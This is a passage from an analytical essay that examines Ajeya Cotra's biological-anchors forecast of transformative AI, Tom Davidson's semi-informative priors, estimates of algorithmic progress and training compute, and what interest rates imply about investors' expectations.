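| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 1 | 3 |

Taken literally, the threefold rate means that the 3 OOM Cotra added to the lifetime figure would have disappeared during 2026. A developer could then train a model equal to an adult human with 1e24 FLOP, only about three times what GPT-3 took. But no measurement of algorithmic progress tests this, because they all compare new models with older models, not with brains. A new method can reach GPT-3's score with a thousandth of the computation without being any closer to doing what GPT-3 couldn't. Sample efficiency shows how the two comparisons differ. Models now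 reach a given score with much less computation than in 2020, yet developers train them on thousands of lifetimes of text, up from 100 for GPT-3.

The calculation also needs a starting value for the factor in 2020, which the survey of artificial organs can't supply. *Open Thread 422*, a later Astral Codex Ten post, highlights commenter David Schneider-Joseph's objection that most of the comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys, had little to do with the machine learning of 2020 and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Even at Cotra's rate, algorithms improve 100- to 1,000-fold in 20 years, so a method that gives nearly the same factor for 2000, 2020 and 2040 must be badly wrong for at least two of those years. Cotra's comparisons of AlphaStar and GPT-3 with animals avoid this objection because those models did reflect the state of the field, but those comparisons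 also suggested a running factor near 1.

### What an error costs in years

The same formula converts an error in the factor into a delay if we use the growth rate of effective compute instead of the rate of algorithmic progress alone. Astral Codex Ten puts that growth at 3.6-fold a year in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts and 10.7-fold a year in Epoch AI's estimate of what actually happened. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gets 11.25-fold a year by multiplying 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms.

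At 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold error moves the date by 1.8 years and a thousandfold error moves it by 5.4. At 10.7-fold, the same errors move it by about one year and 2.9 years. Setting the running factor 100 times too high moves the date by nearly 16 years at the growth Cotra expected around 2050, but by only 3.5 years at the faster rate.

Fast growth therefore makes the inefficiency factor much less important, but only while that growth lasts. If developers stopped increasing the computation they use and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a tenfold error in the factor would shift the forecast by 2.1 years. The shift would be larger if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the improvement depends on larger training runs.

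### Why the forecast came out late

Scott Alexander's 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in Cotra's date to algorithmic progress. In his account, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the actual rate was 200%. By his figures, this underestimate explains about three quarters of the shortfall in annual growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Training runs also grew longer, which the forecasts had not taken into account.

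Alexander thinks Cotra went wrong by relying on Hernandez and Brown. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, with few improvements left to find, while researchers working on the most capable models still had many to find. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because Cotra assumed even slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found.

A single growth rate of 3.6-fold a year also simplifies Cotra's forecast. GPT-3 used 3e23 FLOP in 2020, and reaching the median requirement of 1e35 FLOP at that rate would take 21 years, until 2041. Cotra's date was later because her forecast has growth slowing as spending approaches its limit. At 10.7-fold a year, reaching the requirement would take 11 years, until 2031.

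Alexander took his comparison from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. This is almost certainly *Takeoff speeds update*, though its figures differ from those Alexander gives. It compares growth of about 12-fold a year in Epoch AI's data with about 2.5-fold in the interactive version of Davidson's model. The settings it lists for that version imply that algorithms improve about 1.25-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI found a threefold improvement. Slower improvement in algorithms therefore accounts for a little over half of the shortfall, and slower growth in physical computation accounts for the rest.

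The two accounts also differ on what produced the new date. Alexander writes that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives a date of 2030. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, the faster growth alone moves full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms, gives 2032 by itself, and both changes together give late 2028, or a mean of about 2030 across several scenarios. The report card bases the lower requirement on an estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work in AI research and development, and on Davidson's estimate of how much more computation the remaining tasks need.

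About half of the change in date came from a much lower requirement, so the report card doesn't support the view that Cotra's method needed only a better figure for algorithmic progress. The lower requirement is open to dispute, because 2.5% is a rough judgement and the model is sensitive to it.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* goes further and rejects the method. It argues that estimating the computation needed for advanced AI was the hard part, that Cotra got it seriously wrong, and that averaging several hypotheses doesn't help if the process that produced them is unsound. It also credits much of the recent progress to test-time compute, which means letting a model work longer before it answers. GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. On this view, test-time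 compute, which Cotra didn't model, made up for the smaller increase.

Test-time compute has too small an effect to explain a 20-year error. Ho and a colleague estimated that the first reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training computation. That equals one or two years of growth at the rates above, and a commenter on the essay also put the benefit at about two years. The complaint about the requirement is harder to dismiss, because a forecast can reach a plausible date from a wrong requirement and a wrong growth rate if the errors cancel. Correcting only one doesn't show that the other was right.

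A different challenge comes from research that finds little algorithmic progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold while the computation in the largest training runs grew nearly 5,000-fold. If computation grew four- or fivefold a year, that growth took five or six years, and shared improvements raised efficiency by 40% to 50% a year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given capability halves about every two years, which is at the faster end of Cotra's range. But the estimate excludes methods that developers keep to themselves, and the paper finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others for the same capability. A forecast of the first transformative model depends on the best developer's methods, so the shared rate is probably too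 low for it.

Alexander also credits Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, with pointing out that Cotra's model underestimated the chance of an early date because it used single values, not ranges, for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. This criticism holds whichever rate is right.

### The largest runs of 2026 in 2020 terms

Comparing current training runs with Cotra's hypotheses requires estimating the runs' effective compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs up to 2025 probably exceeded 1e26 FLOP, and that their compute has grown about fivefold a year. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the leading runs of 2026 at about 3e26 FLOP. A reasonable estimate for the largest run of late 2026 is 5e26 FLOP, with a range of 2e26 to 2e27.

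The gain from algorithms is far less certain. The table shows what different annual rates imply after six years.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain since 2020 | 2020-equivalent FLOP, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41-fold (halving every 2 years) | 8 | 4e27 | 2e27 to 2e28 |
| 2-fold | 64 | 3e28 | 1e28 to 1e29 |
| 3-fold | 730 | 4e29 | 1e29 to 1e30 |
| 6-fold | 47,000 | 2e31 | 9e30 to 9e31 |
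| 10-fold | 1 million | 5e32 | 2e32 to 2e33 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates that algorithms became two to five times as efficient each year. Ho himself finds a millionfold gain in six years hard to believe, since the designs of 2019 and 2024 don't look that different. Threefold a year is therefore a sensible central estimate. At that rate, matching the largest training run of late 2026 with 2020 algorithms would take about 4e29 FLOP, with a plausible range of about 1e28 to 1e32.

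The lower end allows for possible double counting. Cotra's "2020 algorithms" already include two to five years of design work, which may cover some of the improvements made since 2020. If it covers 3.5 of the six years of improvements, the gain falls from a factor of 730 to a factor of 16, and the estimate falls to 8e27.

Cotra's inputs predicted physical computation well. Her figures for spending and prices imply a run of about 7e26 FLOP in 2026. Under the slower algorithmic progress she assumed, that is equivalent to about 4e27 FLOP in 2020 terms, 100 times less than the central estimate here. At the growth she expected after 2026, closing that gap would take about five years. This supports Alexander's diagnosis of her forecast up to 2026, provided that algorithmic progress is roughly threefold a year.

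The central estimate of 4e29 lies between the two lowest hypotheses, at 40 times the lifetime hypothesis's central value of 1e28 and 1/250 of the short-horizon value of 1e32. It is more than 3 orders of magnitude below the genome hypothesis, at 1e33, and nearly 5 below the medium-horizon hypothesis, at 3e34. The largest runs have only just reached the lifetime value if the bottom of the range is right, and have reached the short-horizon value if the top is. Growing 10.7-fold a year from 4e29, they would reach the short-horizon value in early 2029 and the medium-horizon value in 2031. At 3.6-fold a year, they would do so in 2031 and 2035.

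## How the forecast rules out cheap routes

The second correction, the already-affordable update, removes requirements so small that somebody would probably have met them by 2020. It raises the median of the lifetime hypothesis from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP. Cotra needed this correction because her distributions are very wide.

Before the update, the lifetime hypothesis gave substantial probability to requirements below 1e23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar. If so little computation were enough, she would have expected some company to have already trained a transformative model, or at least models with a massive economic impact, but neither had happened.

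### Cutting off the low end

Cotra treated the absence of transformative AI as conclusive evidence against requirements below 1e23 FLOP and as no evidence against requirements above 1e27. Between those values, the evidence weakened by the same amount with each order of magnitude. She then rescaled each distribution so that it again added up to 100%.

At her 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the sliding part of the scale runs from $1 million, about what AlphaStar cost, to $10 billion. She thought AI companies would have spent much more than $1 million if they had expected a substantial profit.

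She called this a loose approximation to a Bayesian update. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of a requirement is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance of observing what we observe if that requirement is the true one. Let D(r), the detection probability, be the chance that somebody would have built the system by now if r FLOP were enough. The chance of seeing no such system is then 1 − D(r), so:

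new probability of r ∝ old probability of r × (1 − D(r))

Cotra did not use this notation, but between 1e23 and 1e27 her choice amounts to:

D(r) = (27 − log₁₀ r) ÷ 4

This makes D equal to 1 at 1e23 FLOP, 0.5 at 1e25 and 0 at 1e27. The value of 0.5 means that if a training run costing $100 million had been enough to build transformative AI, there was an even chance that somebody would have done it by 2020.

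The table applies the rule to an invented distribution with a median of 1e27. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses the value of D at the middle of each range.

| Training requirement (FLOP) | Old probability | D | Left after the cut | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1e23 | 15% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1e23 to 1e25 | 15% | 0.75 | 3.75% | 5% |
| 1e25 to 1e27 | 20% | 0.25 | 15% | 22% |
| Above 1e27 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 73% |

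The cut leaves 68.75% of the probability, so dividing each remaining share by 0.6875 gives the last column. The probability of a requirement above 1e27 rises from 50% to 73% only because smaller requirements lost probability. If the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the cut raises its median to about 3e28.

The result depends heavily on D. If Cotra had excluded only requirements below 1e23, this distribution would have lost 15% of its probability instead of 31%. If she had excluded everything up to 1e27, it would have lost 50%. She gives no calculation to support the slope between 1e23 and 1e27.

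### How the cut changes the weights

In Cotra's actual distributions, the cut removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis, about 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis, and less than 5% of each of the others. These losses aren't visible in her charts because the plotting software gives every curve the same total area, so a distribution that loses its low end just looks taller.

A hypothesis that loses probability in this way should also lose credibility, because it gave more probability to something that did not happen. Its new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the share of its distribution that survives the cut. If the six hypotheses and the "none of these" option had started with equal weights of 14%, the cut would have lowered the lifetime hypothesis to about 11%. Cotra gave it 5%, so much of its low weight must come from other considerations.

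She describes the efficient-markets argument as "almost a factor of ~2 update" against the lifetime hypothesis, but the 30% cut she applies is only a factor of about 1.4. A factor of 2 would halve the weight. She may have rounded up, or included evidence that the cut leaves out. Given her final weight of 5%, the starting weight would be about 7% if the cut was 30%, and nearly 10% if it was almost a factor of 2.

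The update changes the overall forecast little. With weights close to Cotra's, it removes only about 4 to 7% of the total probability, nearly all of it from requirements far below the median of 1e35. It mainly lowers the chance of transformative AI within a few years, because that chance depends on small requirements.

### The same argument against the genome hypothesis

Cotra also used the absence of a system that takes little computation to train as evidence against the genome hypothesis, which assumes a model that needs about as much computation to run as the brain but has only 7.5e8 parameters. Such a model would perform about 13 million operations per parameter every subjective second, while ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 per parameter in each pass. She argued that if researchers could easily get good results in language, games or image recognition with so few parameters, they would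 probably be doing it already, because it would save them a lot of training computation.

This argument assumes that the hypothesis requires a new, genome-like architecture. Cotra found another interpretation more plausible, in which researchers train an ordinary network and the genome's size indicates only how many training examples need to be long. To test both interpretations, she estimated the cost of training a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does.

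She assumed that each example lasts one subjective hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. For the model, she chose a size between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3e9 parameters and a running cost of 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. By her usual formula, an ordinary network of this size needs about 6.5e10 examples:

1e11 × 3,600 × 6.5e10 ≈ 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million

It is no surprise that nobody had paid this much for a model with little commercial value. Under the genome hypothesis, the cost is far lower. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so the model would need only about 7.5e8 examples, one for each byte:

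1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8 = 2.7e23 FLOP, or $2.7 million

Cotra gives the cost as $2.25 million, apparently because of a small arithmetic slip, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Despite various attempts, nobody had trained a model that could learn a complex new skill, such as a game, over several subjective minutes. She considered this substantial evidence against the genome hypothesis.

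Neither money nor the amount of practice would have been a serious obstacle. Somebody paid for AlphaStar even though it also had little commercial value. The examples add up to about 86,000 years of play, compared with AlphaStar's 400,000.

The strength of the evidence depends on how likely somebody was to succeed at each price. Suppose there was a 50% chance that somebody would have trained such a model if it cost $2.7 million, and a 5% chance if it cost $200 million. The chance that no such model exists is then 50% under the genome hypothesis and 95% otherwise, so its absence cuts the odds on the genome hypothesis roughly in half. These percentages are illustrative, and Cotra gives none.

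The test also relies on her guess about the model's size. She had seen evidence of mice learning complex behaviours, but none as long or complicated as playing a new video game. If the model needed ten times as much computation, it would cost $27 million even under the genome hypothesis, and it would be less surprising that no such model exists.

Still, this is in one way a better test than the cut-off, which relies on a guess about what companies would have done if transformative AI had been affordable. This test concerns a modest skill that researchers had tried to produce, and it compares two definite prices.

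### Whether Cotra counted the same evidence more than once

Nobody has yet built transformative AI with little compute, and the forecast may have used this fact three times to lower the probability of small compute requirements: to raise the inefficiency factor, to justify the cut-off and to give the lifetime hypothesis less weight.

The same evidence can legitimately set both the cut-off and the weight, because Bayes' rule changes the shape of each hypothesis's distribution and its weight in the same calculation. The evidence is counted twice only if the weight falls by more than the share the cut removed, or if the starting weight was already low for the same reason. Taking off 30% twice would leave 49%, which is close to Cotra's factor of 2, but nothing in her report shows that she did this. She set the final weight by judgement and never stated a starting weight, so nobody can check whether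 she counted the evidence twice.

The running factor seems mostly free of this problem. When Cotra explained it to Filan, she relied on comparisons between human and natural designs, not on the absence of transformative AI. In her check against animals, she did mention that transformative AI might have been affordable for years if her estimate were ten orders of magnitude too high. But she used that check only to rule out very large errors, so it can't have affected the factor much.

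The training factor is less clear. One of Cotra's reasons for a factor of about 1,000 was that GPT-3 and AlphaStar had already learned from many lifetimes of data without being transformative. That evidence therefore helped raise the estimate before she applied the cut.

Suppose that without this consideration she would have chosen a factor of 100. Moving the invented distribution down by one order of magnitude gives it a median of 1e26. The cut then removes about 40% of it instead of 31%, and the new median is about 1e28 instead of 3e28. A tenfold change in the factor changes the median after the cut only about threefold, because the cut removes more of a distribution that starts lower.

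The higher factor makes the lifetime hypothesis's requirement slightly too large, which makes an early date less likely. But more of the distribution also survives with the higher factor, so the hypothesis keeps slightly more weight than it should. The extra weight partly offsets the larger requirement by making an early date more likely.

The more serious overlap concerns sample efficiency. Cotra cited the fact that models need more data than people do as a reason for the factor of 1,000, and again as a reason to give the lifetime hypothesis only 5% weight. But a factor of 1,000 already allows for the 100 lifetimes of data GPT-3 used, so that data use is no longer evidence against the hypothesis.

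Cotra has a partial defence. Her scaling formula implies that a brain-sized model would need far more data than GPT-3, enough to put its training compute well above 1e27 FLOP even if every example lasts less than a second. This is a separate reason to prefer the horizon hypotheses, but the general observation that machines need more examples than people should count only once. Counting it once would justify a weight somewhat above 5%, though the report doesn't give enough information to say how much.

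### Treating past training runs as failed trials

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson took a different approach to the same evidence. He asked what someone should believe about AI timelines if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet produced artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. This standard is more demanding than transformative AI.

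Davidson treated the history of AI as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. He started from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that, after n failures and no successes, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. If each year from 1956 to 2020 was a trial, the 64 failures imply a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule also implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurdly optimistic.

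He therefore used a more general formula:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance that the first trial succeeds, n is the number of failures so far, and v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson called v the number of "virtual successes", as if the forecaster had seen some successes before the trials began. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the first trial has a 1/100 chance of success. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

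Under the formula, failures lower the forecast most for someone who expected early success. With v = 1, Laplace's starting chance of 1/2 falls to 1/66 after 64 failures, a 33-fold drop. Davidson's central estimate for a year of research, 1/300, falls only to 1/364 after the same number of failures.

In the version closest to Cotra's forecast, a trial is not a year but a 1% increase in the computation used by the largest training run, so each order of magnitude contains about 230 trials. Davidson started from what $1 could buy in 1956 and ended with GPT-3, which used 3e23 FLOP and cost about $4.6 million. Spending grew by nearly 7 orders of magnitude and the price of computation fell by 11, so the largest run grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude, which gives about 4,000 failed trials.

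He used biological estimates to set the chance of success on the first trial. His lifetime version assumes a 50% chance of reaching AGI by the time the largest run uses 1e24 FLOP, about as much computation as a brain does in a human lifetime. His evolution version assumes a 50% chance by 1e41 FLOP. It starts counting only at 1e21 FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized model for about two weeks of testing, because failures before that point are uninformative.

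With v at 1, counting in orders of magnitude gives a simple approximation:

chance over the next k orders of magnitude = k ÷ (a + b + k)

In this formula, a is the distance from the starting point to the 50% point, and b is the distance already covered without success. If spending on the largest run rises to $100 million by 2036, k is about 3.3. The lifetime version gives 3.3 ÷ (18.2 + 17.7 + 3.3), or 8.4%, close to Davidson's more exact 8.9%. The evolution version gives 3.3 ÷ (20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%.

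He also tried spreading 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude from 1e21 to 1e41 and leaving the other 20% for larger requirements. The table gives his results for all three versions.

| Version | Orders of magnitude tried by 2020 | AGI by 2036 if spending reaches $100 million | AGI by 2036 if spending reaches $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | about 18 | 8.9% | 16% |
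| Evolution | about 2.5 | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread | about 2.7 | 15% | 29% |

The evolution version makes AGI by 2036 more likely than the lifetime version does, even though its 50% point is 17 orders of magnitude higher. This is because it counts far fewer failures. The lifetime version gave about a 50% chance of success by 2020, so the absence of AGI by then cuts the chance for each further trial roughly in half. In the evolution version, it cuts that chance by only about a tenth.

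Davidson and Cotra use versions of the same update. A failed trial rules out the requirement it tested, so Davidson in effect sets D to 1 for every requirement up to the largest run so far and to 0 above it. This is clearest with the even spread, where each order of magnitude starts with 4% of the probability. Removing the 2.7 orders of magnitude already tried raises each of the others to about 4.5%.

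Cotra's D falls gradually to zero at 1e27 FLOP because she also counted runs that companies could have paid for but never attempted. Davidson's D is 0 at 1e25 FLOP, where hers is 0.5, because nobody had trained a model that large by 2020. His choice is easier to defend for runs that nobody tried. But he also treats one unsuccessful run as proof that it used too little computation, even though a better method might have succeeded with the same amount.

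The two methods also remove different amounts of probability from the lifetime hypothesis. Davidson's version loses about half, close to the factor of 2 that Cotra mentions, while her own distribution loses 30%. The difference comes mainly from how much probability each initially put on small requirements.

A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* objected that there is no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate. If a trial is a 1% increase in computation, the first one is a rise in spending from $1 to $1.01 in 1956, which does look arbitrary. Davidson found that starting from $10 or $100 instead adds only one or two percentage points to the chance of AGI by 2036. Starting at 1e21 FLOP has a much larger effect, because it discards most of the failures. He gave such late starts half the weight when he combined his computation-based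 estimates, which put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 15%. After he included versions based on years and on the number of researchers, his overall estimate was 8%.

Training runs have since grown much faster than Davidson's lower spending assumption implied. The largest run of late 2026, at around 5e26 FLOP, has nearly reached the size that assumption gave for 2036. If the runs since GPT-3 also count as failures, they add 3.2 orders of magnitude of failed trials. By the formula, this lowers the chance for each further trial by about 8% in the lifetime version and 12% in the evolution version. Six more years without AGI therefore make little difference to the chance that the next tenfold increase in computation will produce it. Davidson similarly wrote in 2021 that the failure to develop AGI so far was not strong evidence for a low chance of AGI by 2036. In his framework, a chance below about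 5% has to come mainly from an expectation, before any research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

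## When the absence of a cheap system is evidence

Cotra's straight line for D(r) combines four conditions, and all of them must hold before the absence of a transformative system counts against a requirement of r FLOP. Somebody must have had a suitable method, or been able to find one. Somebody must have been able to pay for the training run, and must have thought it worth trying. And a success must have become visible by now. The detection probability is the product of the four chances, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold:

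D(r) = chance of a method × chance of payment × chance of an attempt × chance of visible success

Modest doubts about each of the four conditions together lower D substantially. If each condition has a 0.8 chance of holding, D is only 0.41. Cotra's value of 0.5 at 1e25 FLOP requires the four chances to average about 0.84.

### Who could have paid, and who would have tried

In 2020, the cost of a training run lowered D only when the compute requirement was fairly large. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and Cotra thought many companies could have afforded runs costing $30 million to $1 billion. Alphabet, which owns the laboratory that trained AlphaStar, reported spending about $26 billion on research and development in 2019. A $100 million run, enough for 1e25 FLOP, would have taken 0.4% of that. A run of 1e27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion, more than a third of Alphabet's research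 and development spending, so it makes sense for Cotra's D to reach 0 there.

But companies spent far less than they could afford. Even GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, cost about $4.6 million. By Cotra's figures, companies could have paid for a run 30 to 1,000 times as expensive as AlphaStar, but none did. She took this as evidence that such a run would not have produced a transformative model. It could equally mean that nobody expected such a run to produce one. In that case, the chance of an attempt was low, and so D was low too.

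Even at 1e23 FLOP, it was not certain that anyone would try to train a transformative system. AlphaStar used that much computation to learn one video game, so its failure to transform the economy is no evidence about what 1e23 FLOP could do on a better task. Cotra's D of 1 below that level assumes that somebody would have chosen a better task. This is plausible for requirements far below 1e23 FLOP, where many groups could afford to experiment, but less plausible just below it.

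If transformative AI required 1e25 FLOP, a company trying to build it would have had to risk 100 times what AlphaStar cost. Few would do that without promising results from smaller models, so the chance of an attempt depends on whether a cheap route to transformative AI would have produced such results first.

### Whether smaller models would have given a warning

Cotra thought it would, because technology usually improves fairly continuously. If the lifetime hypothesis were true, she argued, the value AI adds to the economy each year could jump within a short period from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions. Economic growth would go straight from 3% to 30% a year. She would have expected AI to be adding much more value by 2020 if a transformative model were that close.

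This argument supports the attempt condition. If 1e25 FLOP were enough for a transformative model, a model trained with 1e23 FLOP should already be useful, and its profits should attract funding for larger training runs.

Some signs of this existed in 2020. Cotra described two programs that suggested code as programmers typed, both built on language models with fewer than two billion parameters, and thought such models were already slightly useful for routine work. She also expected models trained on short tasks to automate more than 5% of economically valuable labour, or at least make it much more efficient. Investment later grew rapidly. The lack of such growth by mid-2020 was weak evidence, because the first run of 1e23 FLOP was only about a year old and companies had little time to respond.

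Continuous progress can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year in recent years, and at that rate going from 1e23 to 1e27 FLOP takes less than four years. Progress could pass through every intermediate level and still leave little time for anyone to notice them.

The record since 2020 supports Cotra's view that AI progress is continuous. Astral Codex Ten finds only two breaks in the trends. The size of training runs began growing faster around 2010, and the length of the tasks that models can complete began growing faster around 2024. Neither looks like a jump from modestly useful AI to transformative AI.

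This record covers one family of methods, though. A new method usually starts out worse than the existing one, and in a large field people tend to notice it and invest in it before it becomes the better of the two. Christiano has defended the continuity view partly on these grounds. People may get less warning in software, where a small group can turn an idea into a working system without building factories. Continuity is therefore better evidence against a low-compute neural network than against a low-compute system of some other kind.

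### How soon a success would show

A transformative model takes time to transform the economy after its training ends. Cotra told Filan that she was forecasting the cost of training a single model that would bring about the transformation if many copies were deployed everywhere. Before that can happen, somebody has to build products, buy chips to run the copies and persuade people to use them. A developer might also keep the model for its own use.

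This hardly mattered in 2020, because no model was close enough for anyone to suspect that it qualified, but it matters more now. According to Hindustan Times' *Governments are making a dangerous bet on the AI boom*, AI had not measurably raised productivity by August 2026, and electricity and computing each took decades to do so. Flat productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that no model trained in the past year or two could transform the economy. There is much better evidence that older and smaller models could not, because millions of people have used and tested them.

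### Known methods and undiscovered ones

The argument applies differently to two claims that are easy to confuse:

- Little computation is enough with the algorithms of 2020.
- Little computation is enough with some algorithm that nobody has discovered.

If a known algorithm could produce a transformative model with little computation, companies could have used it, so their failure to produce such a model is evidence against that claim. Byrnes replies to Cotra that this reasoning doesn't apply to the brain-like algorithm he has in mind, because nobody has worked it out yet. "People can't use an algorithm that doesn't yet exist," he writes, so the fact that even rich companies haven't used it isn't evidence of how much computation it needs.

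Cotra's update was officially about the first claim, because her training requirement is based on 2020 algorithms. Even for that claim, the evidence was incomplete in July 2020, because the years she allows for design work had not yet passed.

Undiscovered algorithms belong in Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, where she allowed for breakthroughs that could make an impossible training run feasible. The update behind her low weight on the lifetime hypothesis was not designed to test whether any cheap route exists, including one that depends on a later discovery.

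In the invented distribution from the discussion of Cotra's cut, applying the cut with her values of D removed 31% of the probability. Now suppose there was only a 20% chance that anyone had the right method by 2020, and that her values of D apply only if somebody did. Every value of D is then a fifth as large.

| Training requirement (FLOP) | Old probability | D if somebody had the method | D with a 20% chance of the method | Left after the cut | New probability |
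|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1e23 | 15% | 1 | 0.2 | 12% | 13% |
| 1e23 to 1e25 | 15% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 12.75% | 14% |
| 1e25 to 1e27 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 19% | 20% |
| Above 1e27 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 53% |

The cut now removes only about 6%. If the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, its median rises from 1e27 to about 2e27, rather than to 3e28. A forecaster who thinks the low-compute route depends on an undiscovered method should therefore leave the low end of the distribution almost intact.

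### Why a failed search still counts

Byrnes's reply weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it, because thousands of capable researchers had spent decades looking for better learning algorithms, and some had studied the brain for ideas. If a simple and powerful algorithm existed, they might have found it.

Researchers' failure to find an efficient algorithm is evidence about whether one exists, as well as about how much computation it needs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an efficient algorithm exists that people could understand, and a 20% chance that researchers would have found it by 2020 if it existed. Their failure to find it lowers the 50% to 44%. If the search had a 60% chance of success, their failure would lower the 50% to 29%.

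The search was also more likely to find algorithms that can be tested with little compute. A student can test an idea that needs 1e18 FLOP on one graphics card, and thousands of students can test thousands of variations. An algorithm that works well only above 1e23 FLOP would have looked unimpressive in every experiment that most researchers could run. The chance that a method exists should therefore fall as r rises, and a failed search is the strongest evidence against systems that need extremely little compute.

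The strength of this evidence depends on how broadly one defines the search. Many people worked on machine learning in 2020, but most of them worked on neural networks. If the right approach lay elsewhere, perhaps only a few dozen people had looked for it seriously. A commenter on Byrnes's essay raised the related difficulty that Byrnes's algorithm would have to arrive before the approaches already receiving so much effort, and Byrnes agreed.

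Using an algorithm at scale also takes time after its discovery. Neural networks, which Byrnes uses as a comparison, took seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to a language model with more than a billion parameters in 2019. He expects a new method to take three to six years, because companies could reuse much of the equipment and expertise. One commenter thought it could be quicker, because the commenter and two colleagues had turned a rough mathematical paper into a working system in under a year, though that project ran on an old laptop. If the delay is three to six years, the absence of a system in 2020 is evidence only about discoveries made by 2014 to 2017.

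### Efficient markets

Cotra's other supporting argument is that the lifetime hypothesis conflicts with the efficient-market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect what investors could know. If AI companies were about to produce something worth hundreds of trillions of dollars a year, their shares and the things they buy should have been far more expensive in 2020. She added that she didn't believe markets were always efficient.

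Efficient prices reflect available information, which can't include an algorithm that nobody has found. At most, investors can judge how likely somebody is to find one. The same distinction between known and undiscovered methods therefore applies to the market argument, which can't make up for a weak method condition.

People in a market can also overlook things that are knowable. Yudkowsky made the general case in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He accepts that most people can't beat the stock market, where anyone who spots a mistake can profit from it, which helps correct it. In many other fields, the people who know about an improvement gain nothing by making it, or funders can't tell good ideas from bad ones, so large improvements can go unmade for years. AI research in the 2010s had some of these features. A researcher with a promising algorithm could not bet against the rest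 of the field, and had to persuade an employer or a funder to pay for a large experiment.

Yudkowsky has also pointed to start-ups that succeed where large companies with more money failed. Their success shows that big companies miss opportunities, but it is weaker evidence that a whole industry does. Many start-ups fail for each one that succeeds, and investors who back all of them may earn only an ordinary return for the risk. Because there are so many start-ups, somebody will also pay to test many unlikely ideas, which considerably raises the chance that someone would try an approach requiring a few million dollars.

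### Interest rates as a test of what investors expected

Share prices are a poor measure of whether investors expect transformative AI. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish explain that faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. The prospect of human extinction would lower them. The paper proposes looking instead at long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation), which should rise whether people expect rapid growth or extinction. People who expect to be much richer, or to die, have less reason to save, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

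In an earlier version of the argument, from January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use a standard formula:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (not a computation requirement), ρ is how much people prefer the present to the future, σ is how much they want to keep their spending steady over time, and g is economic growth. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds averaged 0.7% over 2022 and was 1.6% at the end of that year. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

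The jump to 31% assumes that investors are certain. A formula in Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, gives a better idea of what a mere possibility would do. They consider two extreme outcomes, "doom", in which everyone dies, and "bliss", in which people become so rich that extra money is worthless. If investors think there is a probability p of either one before a bond pays out in h years, its annual yield rises by approximately:

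(1 − p)^(−1/h) − 1

| Chance of doom or bliss before the bond pays | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 0.75 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

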